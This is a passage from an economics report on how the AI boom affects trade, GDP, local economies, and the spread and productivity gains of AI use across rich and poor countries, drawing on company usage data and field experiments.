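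South Korea's monthly exports doubled in the year to November 2026, reaching $121.6 billion, and chips made up 51.8 percent of them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI demand drives South Korean exports to record*. Computer exports rose fivefold, mainly because data centres needed storage drives. Chips and computers account for about 85 percent of the total increase. South Korea's industry minister has promised to narrow the gap between large and small companies and to look for growth beyond chips, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's monthly exports hit $121.6 bil. in November on record chip sales* (2026). South Korea had the capable suppliers that Guadalajara lacked, but the boom may still be creating a smaller enclave there.

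The accounts may exaggerate how much the United States loses through imports. An American company that designs a chip and has it made in Taiwan earns much of the chip's price as profit. Carpinelli and colleagues point out that the accounts understate American production if they record the chip as an import at full price and leave out some of the design income.

Once built, the data centres also sell services, and those sales count as American output. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that a new centre's yearly sales could be about as large as the investment in it, and could soon add a similar amount to GDP. They assume that final users buy most of the service, whereas Korinek and McKelvey treat most of it as an input to other businesses, which would add much less to GDP. Neither assumption is supported by good data. Exports of computer services, which include foreign customers' use of American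 data centres, were running at $82 billion a year in late 2025.

### Jobs, electricity and tax near the data centres

A data centre in operation spends little in the surrounding economy compared with what it earns. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 advanced chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building, and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year at advertised prices. Electricity, maintenance and other running costs come to about $0.2 million a year, at most 3 percent of the rent. Discounts for big customers and idle time reduce the income, but running costs would still be a small part of it.

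Virginia has more data centres than anywhere else in the world. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state legislature's audit commission, found that a typical 250,000-square-foot building employed about 1,500 people at the height of construction and about 50 once it was open, half of them contractors. The commission credited the industry with 74,000 jobs across the state, including those at suppliers and local shops, but most of the benefit came from construction and so depends on companies continuing to build.

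The data centres' main local purchase is electricity, which in the island's accounts costs about 30 times as much as data-centre wages. Selling more power should be a useful backward linkage, and could lower other customers' bills if the grid has spare capacity. But when a utility must build power plants and lines, it may spread the cost across all its customers. The Virginia commission found that data centres were covering their costs under existing rates, but that new construction could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical household's bill by 2040.

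When the commission reported, Virginia also waived sales tax on servers and other equipment for operators who invested at least $150 million and created at least 50 jobs paying one and a half times the local average wage. A 6 percent sales tax on the $780 million of equipment in the hypothetical data centre would raise about $47 million, or more than $900,000 for each of 50 permanent jobs, and operators replace their servers every few years. The state wouldn't have collected all of it without the waiver, because some operators would have built elsewhere. Counties could still tax the equipment every year. In five counties with an established industry, data centres provided between less than 1 percent and 31 percent of local revenue. As with mines, how much a government gains depends largely on the terms it agrees with operators.

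The federal government also collects less tax from the AI sector than it could. AI-related products made up 23 percent of American imports in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), but they entered almost free of tariffs because President Trump had exempted them from his new duties, as the Cato Institute shows. American law lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it, so a company that earns $100 and spends $100 on servers owes no federal tax on that profit until later. The AI sector also pays few wages, which are the main thing rich countries tax, so it could grow very large before the treasury noticed. Korinek and McKelvey think that finance ministries relying on standard statistics will underestimate this risk.

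### "Ghost GDP"

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a viral essay published by Citrini Research in February 2026, describes what might happen if the AI sector's income never reached ordinary shops and households. Its preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction", and it is written as a memo from June 2028. In the scenario, companies have replaced office workers with AI, and the workers have cut their spending. Other companies lose sales and respond by replacing more workers. Output still rises in the national accounts, but it never circulates, because machines buy nothing. Citrini calls this output "ghost GDP". Unemployment reaches 10.2 percent and share prices fall by 38 percent (Lichtenberg 2026, *'Ghost GDP,' a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*).

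*We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, an economist's reply, objects that ghost GDP cannot exist because every dollar of output is by definition a dollar of income to somebody. If a cluster of chips does the work of 10,000 office workers, someone owns what it produces. The objection is correct, but there is still reason to worry about who receives that income.

Suppose a company replaces a clerk who earned $60,000 with an AI service that costs $10,000, and its output stays the same. The clerk's pay becomes $50,000 of profit and $10,000 of income for the AI company, so total income in the national accounts is unchanged. But the clerk spent nearly all her pay, and the shareholders may spend only $10,000 of their gain. Unless other people borrow the savings and spend or invest them, shops will sell less. Citrini's spiral could therefore happen as an ordinary shortage of demand. Central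 banks normally fight such shortages by cutting interest rates, and Lichtenberg adds that cheaper goods would stretch everyone's remaining income.

So far the American economy has had too much demand rather than too little. AI companies and the companies that lease data centres to them are spending about $840 billion a year on data centres and equipment, so savings are not lying idle. Furman describes an economy that was already at full employment, with inflation above the central bank's target. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 3.8 percent in the third quarter of 2026. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) cites early evidence that companies are hiring fewer young workers but mostly not dismissing people. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues,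 2026) finds that the effects on jobs are small and mixed.

Some of that consumer spending also depends on AI through share prices, because people who own shares spend more when they feel richer. Furman estimates that the buildout and the rise in share prices together raised GDP by 0.6 percent, twice the effect of the buildout alone. This is a kind of consumption linkage, but it favours households with large shareholdings and can reverse. Furman's model predicts that if the boom in building and in AI shares ended, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year, which is well short of a recession.

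### Capital, chips and power for everyone else

The enclaves described in development economics did little to help the rest of the economy, but they usually didn't harm it. Jennifer Harris, who worked on economic policy in the Biden White House, argued in 2026 that the AI boom does harm other industries by depriving them of capital, chips and power.

Investment figures are consistent with her claim about capital. According to Furman, American private investment excluding computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Over the past year, construction spending on everything except homes, data centres and power fell by 13 percent after inflation, and spending on factories by 22 percent. Home building shrank at an annual rate of 3.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which Rainey blames on data centres. This is plausible because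 extra demand in a fully employed economy leads the central bank to keep interest rates higher, which affects house buyers first.

But the boom may not have caused the entire fall of 0.7 points. Factory building had surged after the government introduced large subsidies in 2022 and was likely to fall back, and demand for offices has been weak since the pandemic. Even if the boom did cause all of it, the fall is only about half of the 1.3 points by which data-centre investment exceeds its old trend. Imports are one reason the two need not match, since a server built in Mexico takes no American factory workers away from other jobs. A sector that buys most of its equipment abroad brings its host country less income, but it also competes less for that country's workers and materials.

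The evidence on chips is stronger, and it concerns the whole world. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make about 70 percent of the world's DRAM, the main working memory in computers and phones, by Soto and colleagues' figures. They have been shifting production towards the special memory that AI chips need, which leaves less capacity for the ordinary kind. 박 (2026) reports in *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다* that the contract price of a standard memory chip rose from $45 in July 2026 to $51 in November. Carollo and colleagues find that higher prices for such goods and for software have raised American inflation. People who buy a phone in Accra also pay more, whether or not they use AI. This resembles the harm that Hirschman's followers noticed when an export crop drew labour away from growing food.

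Shortages may ease as manufacturers expand. Past booms in technology investment raised American import prices by about 1 percent in the first year, but Fiori and colleagues think the pressure could last longer this time because AI companies keep raising their spending plans. The claim about power is harder to judge from national figures. Furman thought in 2025 that electricity prices and interest rates would have been lower without the boom. He made a very rough estimate that growth elsewhere might then have replaced about half of AI's contribution.

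### Productivity and the gains that nobody pays for

If AI were already helping the rest of the economy a great deal, the effect should be visible in productivity. American output per hour grew by about 2.5 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, but workers can produce more per hour because they have more equipment or companies are running their factories harder. A measure that removes both effects grew by only 0.07 percent, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*.

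Soto and colleagues compared industries by how much of their work AI could affect. Finance, information and professional services had faster productivity growth than industries such as construction, but the gap had been fairly steady over time, so AI probably didn't create it. Carollo and colleagues likewise trace most of the recent improvement to causes that predate generative AI. By contrast, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* argues in a March 2026 update that a large upward revision to the national figures was a sign of gains from AI. A single revision is weak evidence, and the figure of 0.07 percent is no better as evidence that AI has had no effect, because such measures vary a lot from year to year. Both sides expect larger effects later. The weak figures also count against the ghost GDP scenario, because companies cannot replace office workers on a vast scale without output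 per worker rising sharply.

Some gains would not appear in these figures, however large they were. Suppose a woman asks a free chatbot to draft a simple will instead of paying a solicitor $200. She has her will and $200 to spend on something else, but the accounts show a loss of $200 in legal services. In many service industries statisticians estimate output from revenue, so a fall in price can look like a fall in production. Jerry Hausman found in 1999 that official American statistics had overstated telephone inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year because they were slow to include mobile phones. Other economists later concluded that the unmeasured gains from free internet services were real but too small to explain the weak productivity growth of the 2000s and 2010s. Korinek and McKelvey accept this, but doubt that it will hold for AI. The benefits of the internet were limited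 by people's time and attention, whereas AI may do the work itself.

When a country buys AI from abroad, its GDP can fall at first. If an accounting firm in Accra pays $1,000 for a foreign AI service and saves $4,000 in clerks' wages, its profit rises by $3,000. But its clients receive the same service as before and the firm now spends $1,000 on an import, so Ghana's GDP falls by $1,000. GDP recovers only when the clerks find other work worth at least that much.

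## What usage records show about who benefits

National accounts record what people pay for AI but very little about how they use it. The companies that run the models know much more because the conversations pass through their computers. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI now publish summaries of AI use by country. These summaries are the best evidence so far on use, which is the main way a country with no AI developer can benefit from AI.

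*Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026), a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, analyses five samples of about a million conversations each with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from January 2025 to February 2026. Anthropic's software matches each conversation to a task, such as modifying existing software, on an American list of the tasks people do in each occupation. From August 2025 the samples also give the user's country, so Fan and Nguyen could combine them with data on local wages and employment.

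They conclude that in developing countries nearly all the gains arise in "a small professional enclave". This enclave is a group of users within a country, whereas Singer's was a producing sector, but in both cases most of the country is outside the enclave.

### The concentration index

Fan and Nguyen borrowed their main measure from health economics, where researchers use it to see whether good health is concentrated among the rich. Their version runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if AI saves time mainly in well-paid occupations, negative if mainly in low-paid ones, and zero if each occupation's share of the time savings matches its share of jobs.

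To calculate it, they rank a country's occupations by pay. Each occupation gets a position R between 0 and 1, which is the midpoint of the part of the workforce it occupies. They also need the occupation's share of jobs, e, and its share of all the working time that AI saves, g. Then

index = (2/μ) × sum over occupations of g × (R − ½) × e

where μ is the sum of g × e. Occupations above the middle of the wage ladder push the index up and those below it push it down.

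In Fan and Nguyen's own example, a country has three occupations of equal size, and software work receives 70 percent of the time savings.

| Occupation | Share of jobs (e) | Share of time saved (g) | Position (R) | g × (R − ½) × e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food service | ⅓ | 0.10 | 1/6 | −0.011 |
| Administration | ⅓ | 0.20 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Software | ⅓ | 0.70 | 5/6 | 0.078 |

The last column adds up to 0.067. Since μ is ⅓, the index is 6 × 0.067, or 0.4. If software work received all the time savings, the index would be 0.67, the maximum for this country because a third of its workers are in the best-paid occupation. For the index to reach 0.98, the best-paid occupation would have to receive all the savings and employ 2 percent of the workforce.

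### Professional work in Tanzania and the United States

Tanzania's index in February 2026 was 0.98. Most countries in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia with incomes below $5,000 a head scored between 0.90 and 1.00, though Kenya scored 0.78. India scored 0.84 and the United States 0.49.

The gap between the American and Tanzanian scores comes mainly from the makeup of each workforce, so it is weak evidence that Americans use AI across a much wider range of work. Professionals hold 23 percent of American jobs, with a further group of better-paid managers above them, while fewer than 5 percent of Tanzanian workers are professionals. American professionals account for 84 percent of the time AI saves in their country. If they had accounted for all of it, the American index would have been 0.53, hardly more than it was. If every conversation in both countries had been about professional work,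 the gap would have been nearly as wide.

The formula also counts an occupation's size twice, since a large occupation tends to have a large share of the time saved and then gets extra weight for its number of jobs. Without the extra weight, the American index is 0.44. Tanzania's would barely change, because almost all its savings are in one group.

Anthropic also classifies the conversation, not the person. A shopkeeper in Dar es Salaam counts as a software developer when she asks Claude to build a website and as an accountant when she asks about her tax return. Björkegren's small manufacturer in Kenya, which would use AI because it can't hire a designer, would show up as a gain for professionals. An index near 1 therefore shows that nearly all the help people get from Claude is professional in kind, but not that professionals are the ones getting it, although in most of these countries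 they probably are.

Anthropic's privacy rules may also exaggerate the concentration. Anthropic withholds any task that only a few people in a country have asked Claude for help with. About 29 percent of conversations are missing from the country figures for this reason or because the software could not classify them, compared with under 3 percent worldwide. The withheld tasks are missing because they are rare in that country, though Fan and Nguyen think the missing conversations resemble the others. A country with a few hundred sampled conversations will keep its most common tasks, often coding, and lose its single question about crop disease. Of the 81 countries with full data in the last three samples, 20 had all their recorded use in one occupational group.

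### Is the concentration falling?

Changes in the index are more informative than its level, because the job shares hardly change between samples. The index fell in 32 of 108 countries between August and November 2025, and in 53 of 110 over the next three months. It switched from rising to falling in 26 countries, 12 of them middle-income.

The mix of Claude conversations worldwide also broadened. Between January 2025 and February 2026, the share about computing and mathematics fell by 4.9 percentage points, while education rose by 4.1, sales by 2.7 and office work by 1.6. As a result, the average American wage in the occupations users were getting help with fell from $82,353 to $77,845.

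But the 53 include every country with a fall, however small, and the falls seem to have been small. Only having English as an official language reliably went with a faster fall, and the difference was about 0.004 over three months. At that rate, the difference would take some 30 years to equal the gap between Tanzania and the United States. Fan and Nguyen suggest that models give better local answers where laws, textbooks and business documents are in English, since the models learned from so much English text. They did not test this explanation directly. They also warn that the index may be falling partly because Anthropic is attracting a more varied set of customers, who could have been using other chatbots all along.

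### A price for the time saved

Fan and Nguyen also estimated what the time AI saves would have cost in wages. Modifying existing software, for example, makes up 4.3 percent of sampled conversations. They assume people have 800 million AI conversations a week across all companies' products, so about 34 million involve this task. Claude estimates that the work takes 3.54 hours without AI and 0.30 hours with it, a saving of 3.24 hours. An hour of an American software worker's time costs $50.89, so the total saving is $5.6 billion a week, or $293 billion a year.

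The same calculation for every task, using each country's own wages, gives $2.7 trillion a year across 86 countries, or 3.4 percent of their combined GDP.

The 800 million figure is a guess that depends on other guesses. An outside estimate puts Claude's monthly users at 18.9 million. Fan and Nguyen assume that half of them are active on any given day and have three conversations each, or about 200 million a week, and that Claude has a quarter of the market for professional use. If Claude has 150 million conversations a week and a 35 percent share, the total is $1.6 trillion. If it has 250 million and a 15 percent share, the total is $6.1 trillion. The central result of that calculation is $2.9 trillion. Applying the same assumptions to the $2.7 trillion figure would give a range of about $1.4 to $5.6 trillion.

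Even the central estimate looks high. Claude estimates that the average task saves about 2.7 hours, so a user who had three such conversations a day would save about eight hours every day. Some programmers may save that much, but it is unlikely that nearly ten million people do. Users probably often ask for things they would otherwise have done quickly and badly, or not at all. In those cases they gain something, but not the hours Claude estimates the work would have taken.

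Fan and Nguyen recalculated the total using the most pessimistic and most optimistic ends of the statistical margins on their time estimates, and it stayed between $2.5 and $2.9 trillion. This check covers random error, but it would not detect a consistent bias if Claude regularly overestimates how long people need for tasks.

Even a correct estimate of time saved would not measure a gain in GDP. If an accountant finishes her reports two hours early, output rises only if someone uses those hours for more work. The estimate would be the same whether she took on new clients, went home early or lost her job. It also leaves out the cost of the AI. If most of the estimated savings in high-income countries, 4.2 percent of GDP, had turned into output, productivity statistics would show it. US statistics have so far shown no clear sign of such a gain.

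The rise in the total, from $1.2 trillion in August 2025 to $2.7 trillion six months later, calls for similar caution. Most of it comes from visits to Claude's website, which nearly doubled. Fan and Nguyen hold Claude's market share constant, so they count any users Claude took from competitors as growth in AI use.

The split of savings between countries depends less on these guesses, because changing the assumed number of conversations changes every country's total by the same proportion. High-income countries account for 96 percent of the savings. The savings equal about 0.6 percent of GDP in middle-income countries and 0.1 percent in low-income ones. Low wages alone cannot explain this difference, because GDP is also lower in low-income countries.

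### What the Claude samples leave out

All of this evidence comes from people chatting with one company's product, Claude. Claude has attracted more programmers than its competitors, which probably makes AI use look more concentrated than it is. Anthropic does not operate in China, so the data leave out the world's second-largest economy, including everyone there who uses Chinese models. Each sample covers a single week. Anthropic last updated its own index in June 2026, four months after Fan and Nguyen's data end.

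The samples also exclude traffic from companies that connect Claude to their own software. About half of that traffic is coding, so including it would make the gains look even more concentrated in well-paid work. Fan and Nguyen, using very rough assumptions, value the time saved through connections to Claude alone at $1.14 trillion a year, but they leave this estimate out of their total.

But business use may reach people who never open a chatbot. If a Ghanaian company used Claude to send farmers planting advice by text message, Anthropic would see requests from the company's software but not the farmers who received the advice. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own computers does not appear in any AI company's records. Nobody knows how common this is in poor countries, where free models ought to be most attractive.

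### Access, frequency and depth

Countries can differ in how many people use AI at all, how often they use it, and how much of their work they give it. Each company publishes a measure of something different, so their reports can seem to conflict when they don't.

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) measures access to AI in each country as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. Microsoft estimates this share from data its own products send back, adjusted for population, internet access and the devices people own. A person who asked one question counts as much as someone who worked with AI all day.

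The newest edition of Microsoft's report on AI adoption came out in September 2026 and covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, 18.8 percent of working-age people worldwide used AI, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language summary, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The table gives the report's figures for richer countries, which Microsoft calls the Global North, and poorer ones, the Global South.

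| Share of working-age people using AI | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI use between North and South is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft stresses, but the ratio has hardly moved, so use is growing at about the same rate in both groups. Much of the gap also reflects internet access, which about 90 percent of people in the North and 66 percent in the South have. Among people with access, roughly 31 percent in the North and 23 percent in the South used AI in early 2026. This comparison is approximate because Microsoft already uses internet access to produce its estimates.

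The series is too short to measure Latham-Proença's lag, so any estimate is a guess. If the South keeps gaining 0.8 points a quarter, it will reach the North's early-2025 level in the second half of 2028, about three years after the North. That would be half the delay for the internet, but it covers only access, not diffusion.

The United States is home to leading AI companies but ranks 21st in AI use, with 33 percent of working-age people using it. In early 2026 the share was 70 percent in the United Arab Emirates and 63 percent in Singapore. Neither country has a company to match the leading American ones, so access, at least, does not depend on having a frontier developer.

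Differences in frequency are much larger. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) divided each country's share of Claude conversations by its share of the world's working-age people. A score of 1 means the two shares are equal. Singapore scored 4.57, Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2, so the average working-age Singaporean had about 23 times as many conversations as the average working-age Nigerian. Some of that gap must reflect how popular Claude is in each country compared with other chatbots, so it doesn't measure the gap in AI use generally.

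There is less evidence on depth of use. Appel and colleagues found that coding made up more than half of Claude use in India, compared with about a third worldwide, and that use spread to education, science and business in countries where people used Claude more. People in low-use countries were also more likely to hand Claude a complete task, even after allowing for differences in the kind of task, while those in high-use countries went back and forth with it more. This may mean that users in poorer countries get less from each conversation. It may also mean that they want the whole job done, as Björkegren expected of firms that have no specialists for AI to assist.

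OpenAI's January 2026 report on differences in advanced use deals more directly with depth of use. OpenAI's wider country data are harder to use because, as Murugan points out, the company ranks countries by ChatGPT use per person but does not publish the rates. An outsider can tell that one country uses ChatGPT more than another, but not whether it uses it twice as much or twenty times as much.

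All three companies gain from appearing indispensable, and each has its own interest in how readers interpret its figures. Microsoft blames the gap on shortages of electricity, internet connections and digital skills, and sells cloud computing to governments that want to fix them. In its report, OpenAI encourages countries to make more use of advanced features that it sells. Anthropic benefits when economists treat its users as representative of the whole economy.

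These interests don't make the figures false. A widening gap between rich and poor is not an obvious selling point, and Anthropic publishes its country data, so Fan and Nguyen could draw their own conclusions. But they could use only the categories Anthropic had chosen. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) concedes that analyses by AI companies "often answer the lab's questions". In a pilot that year, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of Claude use, though its staff still collected the data.

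### What AI could do and what people use it for

Measures of exposure estimate how much of a country's work AI could help with or take over, whether or not anyone there uses it, so they don't rely on the companies' records. Murugan starts from scores that researchers at the International Labour Organization gave each occupation. The researchers asked 1,640 people in Poland how far AI could automate particular tasks and had experts review the answers. A country's exposure is the average of these scores, weighted by how many people work in each occupation.

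Suppose office jobs have an exposure score of 0.45 and all other jobs 0.15. A country with 60 percent of its workers in offices has an exposure of 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.15, or 0.33. A country with 5 percent in offices has an exposure of 0.165. These shares are close to those of the United States and Mozambique. The first country has twelve times the share of office workers but only twice the exposure, because other workers also do some tasks that AI could help with. In Burundi, the least exposed country, subsistence farmers, fishers and gatherers account for 69 percent of the country's exposure.

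Country scores range from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg, and the share of white-collar jobs explains 91 percent of the differences between countries. The method assumes that a job involves the same tasks everywhere, so a nurse in rural Malawi gets the same score as one in Warsaw, although the nurse in Malawi may have no computer.

The World Bank's estimates look more equal because the jobs that AI could improve are nearly as common in developing countries as in rich ones. The Bank separately counts the jobs that AI threatens to automate, which are about three times as common in rich countries. If the two groups don't overlap, they add up to about 21 percent of jobs in developing countries and 33 percent in rich ones. Rich countries are then some 60 percent more exposed, which is broadly consistent with Murugan's finding that Europe and Central Asia are 50 percent more exposed than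 sub-Saharan Africa. The hopeful part of the Bank's result depends on how it divides exposed jobs between those that AI will improve and those it will replace, which is the most speculative step because it depends on choices that employers have yet to make.

The gap between rich and poor countries grows as the measures move from what AI could do towards what people gain from it.

| Measure | Richer | Poorer | Ratio |
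|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs AI could improve (World Bank) | 18.7% in rich countries | 16.2% in developing countries | 1.2 |
| Exposure (Murugan) | 0.37 in Luxembourg | 0.14 in Burundi | 2.6 |
| People using AI (Microsoft) | 28.8% in the Global North | 16.2% in the Global South | 1.8 |
| Claude use per person (Appel and colleagues) | 4.57 in Singapore | 0.2 in Nigeria | 23 |
| Time saved as a share of GDP (Fan and Nguyen) | 4.2% in high-income countries | 0.1% in low-income countries | About 40 |

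The ratios are only a rough guide because the rows compare different groups of countries. The rows for exposure and Claude use compare single countries near the extremes, which inflates their ratios. But even the last row, which averages over whole income groups, shows a far larger gap than exposure or access would predict. Murugan finds the same steep pattern across all countries. A rise of 0.10 in exposure goes with twelve times as much Claude use per person and, on Microsoft's measure, a share of people using AI that is 19 percentage points higher. Suitable jobs are far from the only difference between countries, since exposed countries are also richer and their people are more likely to have good internet connections, digital records and money for a subscription.

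Within a country, the group whose jobs are more exposed to AI may use it less. Women's jobs are more exposed than men's in 126 of the 138 countries with data, because more women work in offices and sales. Yet Murugan cites studies in which women were less likely than men to use AI. If AI improves exposed jobs, women are missing gains that their work would allow. If it replaces those jobs, women may bear more of the losses while men receive more of the benefits.

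### An early stage or a lasting enclave

New technologies usually start out concentrated. Electricity reached American farm households more than 30 years after it reached the cities, as Appel and colleagues note, but it did become widespread. Fan and Nguyen describe their results as a snapshot of a technology that is still spreading. AI seems likely to spread through rich countries and many middle-income ones, because its use is moving from coding into teaching, sales and office work, and these countries have many people who do such work.

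For the poorest countries the evidence points the other way, though less firmly. AI use there is growing, but no faster than in rich countries, so the ratio between them isn't shrinking. The time saved is tiny compared with the size of their economies. Most importantly, the shortage of office jobs that keeps their concentration index near 1 will last for decades unless AI changes it. More access alone could give every Tanzanian professional an excellent assistant and leave most of the country's workers about where they are now. Those workers would gain only if the professionals' work became cheaper or better for everyone else, which conversation records can't measure, or if AI became directly useful to farmers and traders.

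Each new release of data will help show whether the poorest countries are at an early stage of AI use or AI is settling into a lasting enclave. If they are at an early stage, a rising share of their recorded time savings should come from farming, trade and services, and fewer of them should have all their use in one occupational group. The value of the time saved should grow well beyond 0.1 percent of their GDP, and the South should reach the North's 2025 level of access before 2028. If AI is settling into an enclave, the number of users will keep rising but the mix of tasks will stay the same.

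Some changes would be misleading. If a poor country's share of Anthropic's sample grows, more of its rare tasks will pass the privacy threshold and its index will fall, even if people there use Claude for the same things as before. Anthropic could avoid this by calculating the index from all conversations before it removes the rare tasks, since the index alone would reveal nothing about individual users. The ratio in Microsoft's figures will also fall eventually, because the North's figure can't go above 100 percent.

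Usage records cannot show how much a conversation is worth to the user, because the figures for hours saved are Claude's own estimates. To measure that value, researchers need to give AI to some workers or firms and withhold it from similar ones.

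## What experiments and firm surveys show when access is given

Some experiments give an AI tool to randomly chosen workers or firms. Those with and without the tool are otherwise alike on average, so the tool is the likely cause of any later difference in their output. Experimenters have found large gains on many separate tasks, yet most firms that use AI report almost no change in productivity.

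### The early experiments

In the best-known early study, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company, many of them in the Philippines, as the company gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies to customers. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents gained most, while the best agents gained little. The assistant had learned from the best agents' conversations, so its suggestions passed their know-how on to newcomers.

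The company introduced the assistant in stages, and the economists compared agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. This is somewhat weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because managers may have had reasons for choosing who went first. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) nevertheless lists the study among randomised trials.

Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals short writing tasks, such as press releases, and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40 percent less time and got higher marks, and weaker writers gained most.

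The World Bank's list of results on AI and productivity runs from 6 to 88 percent. The top figure is self-reported, from a survey that asked programmers how productive they felt. The largest measured gain came from an AI coding tool, which let programmers finish a set task in 56 percent less time. When 66 large firms gave randomly chosen staff Microsoft's office assistant, those staff spent 12 percent less time on email. In many of these studies the researchers chose the task, and the largest gains came on tasks that suited AI well.

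*Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a large test at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, which gave an AI assistant to randomly chosen customer service agents who handle complaints and returns. The gap between stronger and weaker agents narrowed here too, though the assistant could disrupt the best agents' routines. The study separates the effect of offering the assistant from the effect of using it. For example, if half the agents use it and the offer raises the group's output by 5 percent, using it raises users' output by about 10 percent. The effect of the offer is more relevant to a government that can provide access but can't make anyone use it.

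### Experienced workers and newer tools

Experts fared much worse in a trial by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. According to Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the programmers thought it was helping them.

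METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, when many programmers had started using agents, AI programs that carry out a whole task with little supervision. This time ten programmers from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4 percent less. Either result could be due to chance. For the returning programmers, the plausible range is from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more.

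METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI tended to stay out of the trial. Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One programmer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made people less willing to work without AI.

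In an invented example, a programmer has ten tasks that each take four hours without AI. AI halves the time on five of them and doesn't change the rest, saving her 10 of 40 hours, or 25 percent. If she submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will show no gain. As the tools improve, fewer people will agree to work without them, so trials of this design may understate the gains most when the gains are largest. METR is considering shorter trials, higher pay and fixed tasks. Its figures are also for the tools of 2025, which have improved since.

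The gains from access also depend on skill in using AI. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports an experiment in which people taught themselves a technical subject, some with a language model and some with ordinary materials. Those with the model did better on average. Their gains depended on how well they could question the model and check its answers, not on their grades or prior knowledge. People who questioned and checked the model poorly gained little, and some did worse than they would have without AI. Giving people diagrams of the main concepts reduced the differences.

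### Business advice in Kenya

A support agent can copy a suggested reply, but the owner of a struggling shop has to decide which suggestions suit her business. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Nicholas Otis and colleagues tested whether AI could help with such decisions. They recruited 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs who ran farms, restaurants, clothing shops and internet cafés, according to Columbia Business School. Half got a WhatsApp assistant that used OpenAI's GPT-4, and the others got training guides from the International Labour Organization.

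Over about two and a half months, the assistant had no detectable effect on average revenue or profit. The World Bank calls it successful except among less profitable businesses, a more favorable assessment than this result supports. The assistant made businesses that had been doing badly perform nearly 10 percent worse, and it may have made those that had been doing well perform more than 15 percent better. The evidence that its effect differed between the two groups is stronger than the evidence that the second group gained.

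Strong and weak businesses asked similar questions and got similar advice, but the weaker ones more often followed generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising. Suppose a food stall sells 100 meals a day at $2 each, and each meal costs $1.50 to make. The stall earns $50 a day. If the owner cuts the price to $1.80, she has to sell 167 meals a day to earn the same amount. An experienced owner would probably see this problem before cutting the price.

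In Kenya, the gains went to people who were already ahead, the reverse of the pattern in the customer-support studies. David Holtz, one of the researchers on the Kenya study, says there is some evidence that human coaches can help fill the gap in expertise. The assistant costs only a few dollars per person, which would leave money for coaching. A newer model might also tailor its advice better than GPT-4 did.

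### Teachers in Sierra Leone

Looking up facts requires less judgement than running a business. In *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?*, Björkegren, Choi and colleagues (2025) studied 469 teachers in Sierra Leone who sent 40,350 queries to a WhatsApp chatbot over 17 months. Most schools there have no internet connection, and mobile data is expensive. An average search result used about 2,500 kilobytes of data, while an AI answer used less than one. By 2024, a thousand AI answers cost $0.30, including the computing, while the data alone for a thousand search results cost $2.41. Two years earlier, the AI answers would have cost about $31.

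The researchers also asked 25 teachers from around the world to rate answers without knowing the source of each one. They found wrong information in 10 percent of the AI answers and 31 percent of the search results, and judged the AI answers more helpful.

This is good evidence that AI can bring information to places the web barely reached. But all 469 teachers had the chatbot, so the study can't show whether it improved their lessons or their pupils' results. The median teacher also used it only about one day a month, and the share of teachers active each month fell from 70 percent at the start to about 25 percent by the end.

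Evidence on results is also scarce in other public services. The World Bank reports that only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

### Teaching firms where to use AI

The experiment in *Mapping AI into Production* tested the effect of know-how instead of access. It covered 515 start-ups that aimed to grow fast, in both middle-income and rich countries. The researchers showed a randomly chosen group how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. These start-ups found 44 percent more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others.

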